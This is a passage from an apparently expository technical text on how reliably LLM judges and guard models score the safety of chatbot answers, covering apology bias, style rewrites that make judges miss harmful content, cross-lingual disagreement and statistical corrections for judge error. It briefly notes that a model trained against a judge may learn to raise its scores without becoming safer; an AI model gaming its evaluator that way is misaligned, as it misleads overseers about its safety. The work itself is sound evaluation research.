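Like guard models, judges sometimes give no readable rating, so the software needs a fallback rule. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, calls 50 harmful, calls 920 safe and gives 30 unreadable replies. The measured share of harmful answers is 5.0% if unreadable replies count as safe, 5.2% if the tester drops them, and 8.0% if they count as harmful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats parsing failures and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability, along with its accuracy, biases and whether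 its errors are independent of other judges' errors.

### Agreement with human labels

Meta-evaluation usually begins with a set of answers that people have labelled. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree, but this can be high by chance when most answers are safe. Suppose that people and a judge label 100 answers as follows:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
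|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| People: safe | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, so observed agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa, the statistic introduced earlier for human annotators, compares this with the agreement expected if both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. They would both say "harmful" 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time and both say "safe" 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the time, which makes 83.6% in total:

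κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39

The judge does only modestly better than chance, and it misses six of the ten harmful answers. A judge that called every answer safe would also agree with people 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

One weakness of kappa is that it changes with the share of harmful answers. A judge with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are harmful, but 0.59 when a tenth are. Kappa also counts misses and false alarms equally. A tester who wants to use the judge on other material therefore also needs its recall and false positive rate.

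A judge might agree closely with accurate labels without recognising harm. Models often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge could score well by treating apologies as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges for this kind of shortcut, using 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 safety-related prompts. Three people had compared the answers in each pair. The judges agreed with the majority of the three on 62–71% of pairs overall, but none reached 60% on self-harm.

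The researchers then paired each answer with a copy that added only an opening apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the apologetic copy safer, choosing it 97 percentage points more often than the original. Cohere's Command R chose the original 49 points more often than the apologetic copy.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers still raised its win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, which is enough to make a model look safer merely because it apologises more. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily less sensitive to such features. Testing a judge on a labelled set will not reveal this problem if most of the safe answers in the set contain an apology.

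### Repeated runs and panels of judges

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input, even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. Testers usually use this setting and assume that the verdicts will repeat. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same comparisons at temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%. They attribute this partly to servers processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations and can change a close verdict.

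Most of these changes cancelled out, and no model's overall win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. Small random errors like these have little effect on an average over thousands of answers. They matter more in a live filter, where a borderline message might get through on one attempt but not on the next.

Repeatability is weak evidence that a judge's verdicts are right. Mixtral 8x7B repeated every verdict but favoured the apologetic copies by 40 points. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a similar pattern in a test of 21 judges that compared answers for general quality. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when it was given each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Judges that rate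 one answer at a time can't have this bias, but they can repeat other mistakes just as consistently, and averaging more runs of the same judge will not remove those mistakes.

Testers therefore sometimes use several judges and take a majority vote. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly because two of them had opposite position biases. The panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than individual judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts.

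*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives stronger reasons for caution. Its researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, in some cases with attacks designed to overcome refusals. A judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark selected the answers it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of those. They judged only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper attaches 78% to the harmful answers and 22% to the harmless ones, but its counts show the reverse.)

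The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, on a balanced selection of 2,746 of these answers. On average, the judges did little better than chance. The sample contained only answers that an automatic judge had already called harmful, so it left out the many plain refusals that most judges would have classified correctly. The result is therefore not a general accuracy rate for safety judges, but it does show that these judges are poor at checking whether another judge was right to call an answer harmful.

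For some of the harmful requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% when the other three were all wrong about an answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near its usual level. A majority vote cannot correct errors that most of the judges share.

### Rewriting the same answers

To test whether style affects a judge, researchers can rewrite answers without changing how harmful they are. Eiras and colleagues did this with 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from JailbreakBench, each labelled by a majority vote of three people. They had another language model rewrite the answers as bullet points, formal news and stories. People who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewrites, and their labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the answers in every style.

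The table compares four safety judges on the original answers and on the stories.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | False positive rate: original | False positive rate: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

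The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose by 0.24, so it missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers instead of six. The news style raised the rate to 24%, while bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

The exact size of these changes is uncertain because there were only 50 harmful answers. But the judges read the same content in both versions, and the human labels barely changed, so differences in subject or difficulty can't easily explain the largest increases. Three of the judges also raised fewer false alarms on the stories, as they would with higher thresholds. Llama Guard 3 raised slightly more, so the same correction would not work for all four.

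This could distort a comparison between two chatbots. If each gave 100 harmful answers but one wrote in a narrative style, the HarmBench classifier would count about 88 harmful answers from the plain chatbot and 64 from the narrative one, making the narrative one appear safer when it was not. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberately manipulating the answers could distort the results far more than an incidental change of style.

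Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation built the Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool that produces such tests automatically. It uses a language model to rewrite answers from a benchmark. Some rewrites should leave the verdict unchanged, such as paraphrases, longer versions and changes to spacing. Others reverse the correct verdict, to check that the judge's verdict changes too. The tool also submits exact copies. A person can accept, edit or reject each rewrite before it goes to the judges.

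The researchers tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label on HarmBench and on FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety.

| Version of the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 68% | 83% |
| Changes to spacing (three tests) | 50–62% | 73–83% |
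| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that none of the judges was uniformly reliable, and that layout changes generally reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did, except on FORTRESS. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more data. They say they used ten items from each of these benchmarks, but some HarmBench scores, such as 53.3%, are impossible with ten items and suggest 15. With so few items, one verdict can move a judge's score by seven to ten percentage points. On HarmBench, the judges did better on paraphrases and longer versions than on exact copies, which suggests chance explains much of the variation.

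The scores also combine errors in judging the original answer with errors caused by changing it. A judge that misjudged the original and repeated its verdict after a spacing change would lose a point, even though the spacing had no effect. Compared with their scores on exact copies, which provide a rough baseline, the judges scored 6 to 18 points lower on HarmBench after the spacing changes.

The four judges were much less accurate on a six-point scale for student essays, with averages between 37% and 53%. Matching one of six grades is harder than matching a yes or no, and a judge that gave a 4 instead of a 5 counted as wrong. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's grades were off by only 0.23 points on average. Accuracy doesn't measure how far off a grade is, so a tester who uses a long scale also needs to report the average error.

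Dev and colleagues also tested the judges on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of 16 records that the researchers had altered to break the grading rules, while the other judges missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of 16 acceptable records, and the others flagged one each. These two judges had the same overall accuracy, which suggests, though the samples are small, that equally accurate judges can differ in whether they mostly miss violations or mostly flag acceptable records.

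### Six judges in six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether judges agree about less obvious kinds of harm. Of its 356 prompts, 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring, and 56 concerned violence, crime and other overt harms. GPT-4o mini answered them all in English, and Google Translate produced versions in French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

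Six judges then answered yes-or-no questions on six criteria: whether the response refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave warnings and took account of cultural cues. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command A.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but can handle more than two judges. A negative value means that they agreed less often than they would by chance. These are the results for the English answers:

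| Criterion | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Overt harms: raw agreement | Overt harms: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

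The judges agreed fairly well about whether an answer to an overtly harmful prompt was safe, and very well about whether it was a refusal. On professional advice and automated decisions, their agreement about safety was no better than chance.

One unusual judge can account for much of a result like this. Suppose five judges pass every answer and a sixth fails three-quarters of them. The average pair of judges would agree on 75% of answers, but alpha would be −0.14. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice and decisions as unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges usually passed them. A more detailed policy might have settled this disagreement, which was about policy. Still, a product that used Haiku as its judge would behave very differently from one that used Llama 3.3.

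The researchers also tested whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same when GPT-4o mini rewrote its own answers about advice and decisions in ten ways. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts agreed 98.9% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.13 because it gave nearly every answer the same label. Haiku had a lower raw agreement, 84.8%, but an alpha of 0.65. Some changes of verdict may have been reasonable, because the rewrites included a more confident version and a more cautious one, and a cautious answer about a loan, for example, may well be safer.

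Translation caused further inconsistencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one Hindi answer as unsafe because it lacked warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them. On overt harms, the judges' alpha for safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, although raw agreement stayed above 90%. Machine translation errors may have contributed to this drop.

The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right, if any. It does show that the choice of judge could largely determine a safety score for financial advice, but would usually matter less for the violent and criminal prompts.

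### The dispute over validity

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the use of LLM judges has outpaced the evidence that they work. They take their terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, where a reliable measure gives consistent results and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a judge that always gives higher scores to responses that apologize may be perfectly reliable without being a valid judge of safety.

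Chehbouni and colleagues' main objection is to the human labels used to validate judges. Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but this only helps if the ratings are sound. Chehbouni and colleagues point to decades of vague instructions and inconsistent definitions in the evaluation of generated text. For example, human raters for the SummEval benchmark compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later researchers had LLM judges rate the same summaries for "fluency" one at a time or in pairs, on scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, and sometimes with a different definition or none. The human raters and the judges were given different tasks, so a correlation between their scores is difficult to interpret.

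They also argue that safety judges may respond to proxies for safety, and cite the apology experiment as evidence. A judge's explanation offers little reassurance, because even a plausible one may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. When developers use judges both to train a model and to test it, the model may learn to get better scores from the judge without becoming safer.

Defenders of LLM judges usually reply that human labels are also noisy and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another, and Eiras and colleagues consider human evaluation infeasible at the scale of modern testing. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper and could spare people from reading traumatic material. But they object that the price of a verdict doesn't reflect effects such as energy use and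 the lost income of people who label data for a living.

Because human labels contain errors, testers shouldn't expect a judge to agree with them perfectly. If the labels and the judge are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. A judge with 82% agreement may therefore be more accurate than that figure suggests. But if the judge makes the same mistakes as the human labelers, it could agree with them on every item and still be right only 90% of the time. Testers therefore can't determine a judge's accuracy from agreement alone.

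The reply is right about cost, but it does not show that judges are valid. Weak human labels are a reason to improve the labels, for example by adding annotators or asking experts, but they are not evidence that a judge is accurate. Testers can make a fairer comparison by measuring how often the judge agrees with the majority of a human panel and how often one additional person does. If the judge does as well as that person on the kind of material it will later score, using it there is reasonable. A good result on general chatbot answers would not justify using it on legal advice or on answers in Telugu.

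Norman and colleagues found that a judge's ranking can vary widely between general benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on a set of human preferences, but 20th on a set that mostly tested whether answers were correct. With a human-labelled sample of the material in question, a tester can also estimate the judge's error rates and correct the final score for them.

### Preference for a judge's own model family

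Judges may also favour answers from models related to them, which researchers call self-enhancement bias or self-preference. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave inflated scores to answers from their own model family. They also describe "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model trained on data generated by the judge or a closely related model. The effect is stronger when the two models are more closely related. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also lists self-preference among the known problems with judges.

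This evidence is mainly about the quality of answers and may not apply to judgments of harm. If it does, an output filter from the same family as the main model would let too many harmful answers through, and a company that tested its chatbot with its own judge would report too few of them.

A raw difference in scores is not enough to show the bias, because one family's answers may really be safer. Suppose people find 8% of family A's answers harmful and 12% of family B's, while a judge from family A finds 4% and 11%. Family A looks four points safer by the human ratings and seven points safer by the judge's, so the judge adds three points. Those three points might still reflect a preference for family A's style that a judge from another family could share. Running the same test with judges from several families would help separate that preference from a bias toward the judge's own family.

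Few safety studies are set up to do this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant acknowledge that some of their judges compared answers from their own model family with answers from others, which could have affected the results. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and was also one of the judges. It gave every answer about advice and decisions the same safety verdict, in all six languages. Self-preference is not needed to explain this, because the agreement figures imply that Command A, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, which come from other companies, each gave a single verdict to about 98–99% of the same answers.

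## Correcting a result for the judge's errors

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a chatbot, and an LLM judge labels 30% of the answers harmful. The tester then adds a filter and repeats the test, and the judge labels 6% harmful. The judge misses some harmful answers and labels some harmless ones harmful, so neither figure is the true share of harmful answers. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of error can estimate the true shares.

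Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed applying this correction to LLM judges' scores, which researchers usually report uncorrected.

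### The correction and its assumptions

Let θ be the true share of harmful answers and p the share that the judge flags. A judge with recall r and specificity s flags a share r of the harmful answers and 1 − s of the harmless ones, so

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

The top line removes false alarms, and the bottom line scales up what remains to allow for misses. If the judge has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the results are:

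- without the filter: (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 33.3%
- with the filter: (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75 = 1.3%

The filter prevented an estimated 80% of the harmful answers based on the raw figures, and 96% based on the corrected ones. If the corrected figures are right, about 49 of the 60 answers the judge flagged in the second test were harmless.

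The second figure is very sensitive to the judge's error rates:

| Judge's recall on filtered answers | Judge's specificity on filtered answers | Corrected share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 2.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | −1.4% |

Raising specificity by one percentage point doubles the estimate, and lowering it by one point reduces the estimate to zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share. Researchers often replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did when it corrected GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether reviewers had made similar points. A zero obtained this way means that false alarms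 could account for all the flags, but some answers may still have been harmful.

The correction assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge has the same recall and specificity on the labelled answers as on the test answers. It also requires r + s to be greater than 1, which means that the judge flags a larger share of harmful answers than of harmless ones. If r + s equals 1, the judge's verdicts give no information about θ, and the formula divides by zero. The labelled set does not need the same share of harmful answers as the test, so a tester can label equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

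No correction can help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, includes a batch in which the judge reported no defects but people found some. Where the judge did report defects, its recall of about 0.2 implied that a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29–56%. The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration because it measured recall on patterns of defects, not on individual turns of conversation. If a filter and a judge share a blind spot, the judge could likewise flag nothing, and the tester would see a perfect score for the filter.

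### Why a filter changes the judge's error rates

In a before-and-after test, a single measurement of the judge's error rates may not be accurate for both results, because the filter changes which answers the judge grades. Suppose the unfiltered chatbot gives 200 obviously harmful answers and 100 subtly harmful ones, and the judge catches all of the obvious ones and 40 of the subtle ones. Its recall is 240 out of 300, or 80%. If the filter then stops every obviously harmful answer and leaves only subtly harmful ones, the judge's recall falls to 40%, although the judge has not changed.

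Specificity changes too, partly because of how the tester counts blocked prompts. In the first example, the unfiltered chatbot gave about 667 harmless answers, and the judge wrongly flagged 33 of them. Suppose the filter leaves those answers alone and replaces harmful ones with a standard refusal, which the judge never flags. The judge will still wrongly flag the same 33 answers, so about 27 of its 60 flags must be correct. That implies 33 harmful answers (3.3%) if recall is 80%, or 67 (6.7%) if it is 40%. The refusals raise the judge's specificity from 95% to about 96.5%, and the filter prevents 80–90% of the harm, rather than the 96% calculated with the original specificity.

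Specificity can also fall if the tester leaves blocked prompts out of the count. The input filter may remove mostly blunt requests that the main model would have refused anyway. Those refusals were easy for the judge to recognise as safe, and the remaining harmless answers may be harder to recognise.

Medical researchers call this kind of change a spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity also depends on how severe the cases are. A good filter makes harmful answers rarer and less blatant, so a tester should expect the judge's recall to fall.

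A judge that is equally accurate in both conditions can still report different rates of harm when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers to half of the attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Its recall is therefore 76% and its false positive rate 16% on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. To do this in a filter test, people need to label answers from both conditions.

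Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two systems' results with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. The correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points lower, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points lower, which excludes the true difference.

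The reason is the formula's denominator, r + s − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A mismatch in error rates causes an error in the corrected result proportional to 1/J. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which made the estimate useless.

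Fiedler proposes checking J for each system, and the difference between the two, before trusting a corrected comparison. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J was within the range of chance. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. His questions had right and wrong answers, so the study does not show how much a safety filter changes a judge's error rates. But the same algebra applies to safety filters, and in the example above, a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.40 reduces J from 0.75 to 0.35.

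### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Even with separate labels for each condition, the tester has only estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge reads n answers, and people label m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones to measure recall and specificity, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)²

The three terms in the top line come from the limited number of test answers, the uncertainty in recall and the uncertainty in specificity. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 filtered answers and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. Treating the error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of about ±2 points around 1.3%. Including their uncertainty widens it to about ±6 points, so the true share could be between zero and 7%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in specificity, because almost all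 the filtered answers are harmless and any error in the false positive rate applies to all of them.

In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduces this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the confidence interval includes zero. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

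A tester can narrow the interval by dividing the labels unevenly. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten answers of each kind, followed by an allocation of approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − s) / (1 − r)]

For the filtered answers, this gives about eight harmless labels for every harmful one. With the same 200 labels, the interval shrinks from ±6 to about ±4.7 points. But only about 23 labels remain for measuring recall, too few to measure a fall in recall precisely.

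Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The simulated judge was right on 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true accuracies, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

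They then used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots, with 10% of the human votes as labels. The intervals contained the true figure in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to tell similar chatbots apart. In both tests, the judge's error rates were the same in the labelled set and the test set, by design or because the split was random. The results therefore support the arithmetic, but they don't test the assumption that the error rates match, which is the one a filter is most likely to break.

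### Prediction-powered inference

A second method avoids estimating recall and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of model predictions, without making any assumptions about the model. For an LLM judge, the steps are:

1. The judge labels all the answers.
2. People label a random sample of the same answers.
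3. The tester finds the difference between the human and judge rates on that sample.
4. The tester adds this difference to the judge's rate on the other answers.

Suppose the judge flags 30% of all the unfiltered answers. In a random sample of 200 of them, it flags 62 (31%) and people consider 68 (34%) harmful. The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for all the answers is 33%.

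A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone.

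Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about which method to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of harmful answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not. Both are right under their own assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the answers under test, and Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

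The first assumption is much safer for a filter test, because the tester can make it true by drawing a random sample from each condition, but can't keep a judge's recall the same after a filter has removed the easy cases. In Fiedler's biology test, only the weighted method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8, so even this method is unreliable with a very poor judge.

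### How many answers people need to label

The table compares the methods on the filter example, using Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to give the approximate half-width of each 95% interval in percentage points. The calculations assume that people label 200 randomly chosen answers in each condition, that the judge can read an unlimited number, and that the judge has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 throughout.

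| Method | Without the filter (33.3% harmful) | With the filter (1.3% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.4 | ±4.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±4.4 | ±3.1 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±4.2 | ±1.5 |

The judge clearly helps when the answers are unfiltered. After filtering, its false alarms greatly outnumber the harmful answers, so the tester would do better to ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even the best weighting barely improves on the human labels alone. The figures for filtered answers are rough, since 200 answers would contain only two or three harmful ones. If people found three, an exact confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

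Lee and colleagues found a similar limit. Even with unlimited verdicts from a judge whose recall and specificity were both 95%, their correction would be less precise than human labels alone whenever the true rate was below about 6%. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal and below 85%, the correction is less precise than human labels alone whatever the true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also found that tests based on a corrected judge only sometimes beat tests based on human labels alone, typically when the judge had high recall and few false positives.

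To plan the number of labels, a tester needs to know how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the judge's verdicts explain. For an interval of ±w with the best weighting and unlimited judge verdicts, the number of human labels is about

(1.96 / w)² × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − R²)

In the example, R² is about 0.60 without the filter and 0.13 with it. Measuring the unfiltered rate to within 5 points would take about 340 human labels without the judge or 140 with it. Measuring the filtered rate to within 1 point would take about 510 labels without the judge or 440 with it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a sample-size formula for this kind of design and notes that R² has to come from a pilot study. For a filter test, the pilot should cover both conditions, because an R² from unfiltered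 answers would greatly overstate how much the judge helps on filtered ones.

Measuring the judge's recall on filtered answers is a much larger task, because people would have to read about 7,500 answers to find 100 harmful ones. Reading only the answers that a judge has flagged takes less work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took this approach, then multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. This correction removes false alarms but does not account for misses. In the filter example, it would give 1.1% whether the judge's recall was 0.80 or 0.40, although the true rate would be 1.3% in the first case and 2.9% in the second.

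People therefore have to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates measured on a convenience sample will make the correction wrong if the judge is less accurate on risky or widely seen content.

The tester may also need labels to choose the judge. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides the human labels available before deployment among proposing candidate panels of judges, fitting the rule that combines their verdicts, and choosing between the candidates. It keeps a further set to test the final choice. If a tester tries ten judges on the same 200 answers and keeps the best, that judge's measured error rates will probably be too low, because it is likely to have been lucky on those answers. Measuring the error rates on newly labelled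 answers would avoid this, but those labels come from the same limited supply.

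## Small models as evaluators of filters

Human labels are scarce, so testers often use a model for most of the scoring, and a small model is the cheapest choice. "Small" has no agreed limit, but in practice it covers open models with up to about 30 billion parameters and the budget versions of commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, whose parameter counts are unpublished.

A small model can be the filter or the evaluator that scores the filter, and much of the evidence for small models concerns the first role. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompt filters at Apple, with 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The smaller filter had a higher F1 than the larger one on both WildGuard's test set (0.79 against 0.74) and ToxicChat (0.23 against 0.21). The ToxicChat scores are poor, since a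 filter that flagged every prompt would get about 0.13. Training the smaller model on a cleaned data mixture that included ToxicChat examples raised its ToxicChat score to 0.69, so the training data mattered far more than the model's size.

This result does not carry over to evaluators, because their errors have different consequences. If a small filter misses a harmful prompt, a test with sound labels will count the miss. But if a small evaluator is scoring the filter and also overlooks the prompt, the miss goes uncounted and the filter's score is too high. Speed also matters less for an evaluator, which can usually run overnight, than for a filter, which has to answer while a user waits.

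### Cost, privacy and fixed weights

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three LLM judges from their vendors' low-priced ranges. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which has 27 billion parameters. All five made the same 5,003 judgements. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons. The material was mostly essays, dialogue and chatbot answers with quality ratings, so the accuracy result may not hold for safety labels.

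Jev's 5,003 judgements cost about six cents, and those of the most expensive LLM judge cost about $20. At the same prices, ten million judgements would cost about $126 with Jev and $41,000 with the LLM judge. That difference matters to a company that scores all its traffic, but a tester who needs 2,000 verdicts for a before-and-after test would save only about $8, which is a poor reason to accept a weaker evaluator.

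Speed matters more when the judge works inside a running system. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) argues that limits on time and throughput make the largest models impractical as judges in systems of AI agents, where a judge may have to check many steps.

A small model can also run on the tester's own machines, which keeps the text private. This matters when the text is, for example, a conversation about suicide. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used an open model with 122 billion parameters, only about 10 billion of them active for each token, to label 25,974 TikTok comments for hate speech. Renting the four processors it ran on would have cost about $7 in one configuration and $73 in another.

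Finally, a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, and Rao and Callison-Burch used undated model names for their LLM judges, so someone who repeats their test may get different models. Testers also can't set the temperature to zero on some hosted models, as *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) found with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Because a downloaded model's weights are fixed, a tester can use it to compare this month's filter fairly with last month's. But its mistakes are fixed too, and a developer who keeps tuning a filter against it may end up fitting the filter to those mistakes.

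### Small and large judges on safety labels

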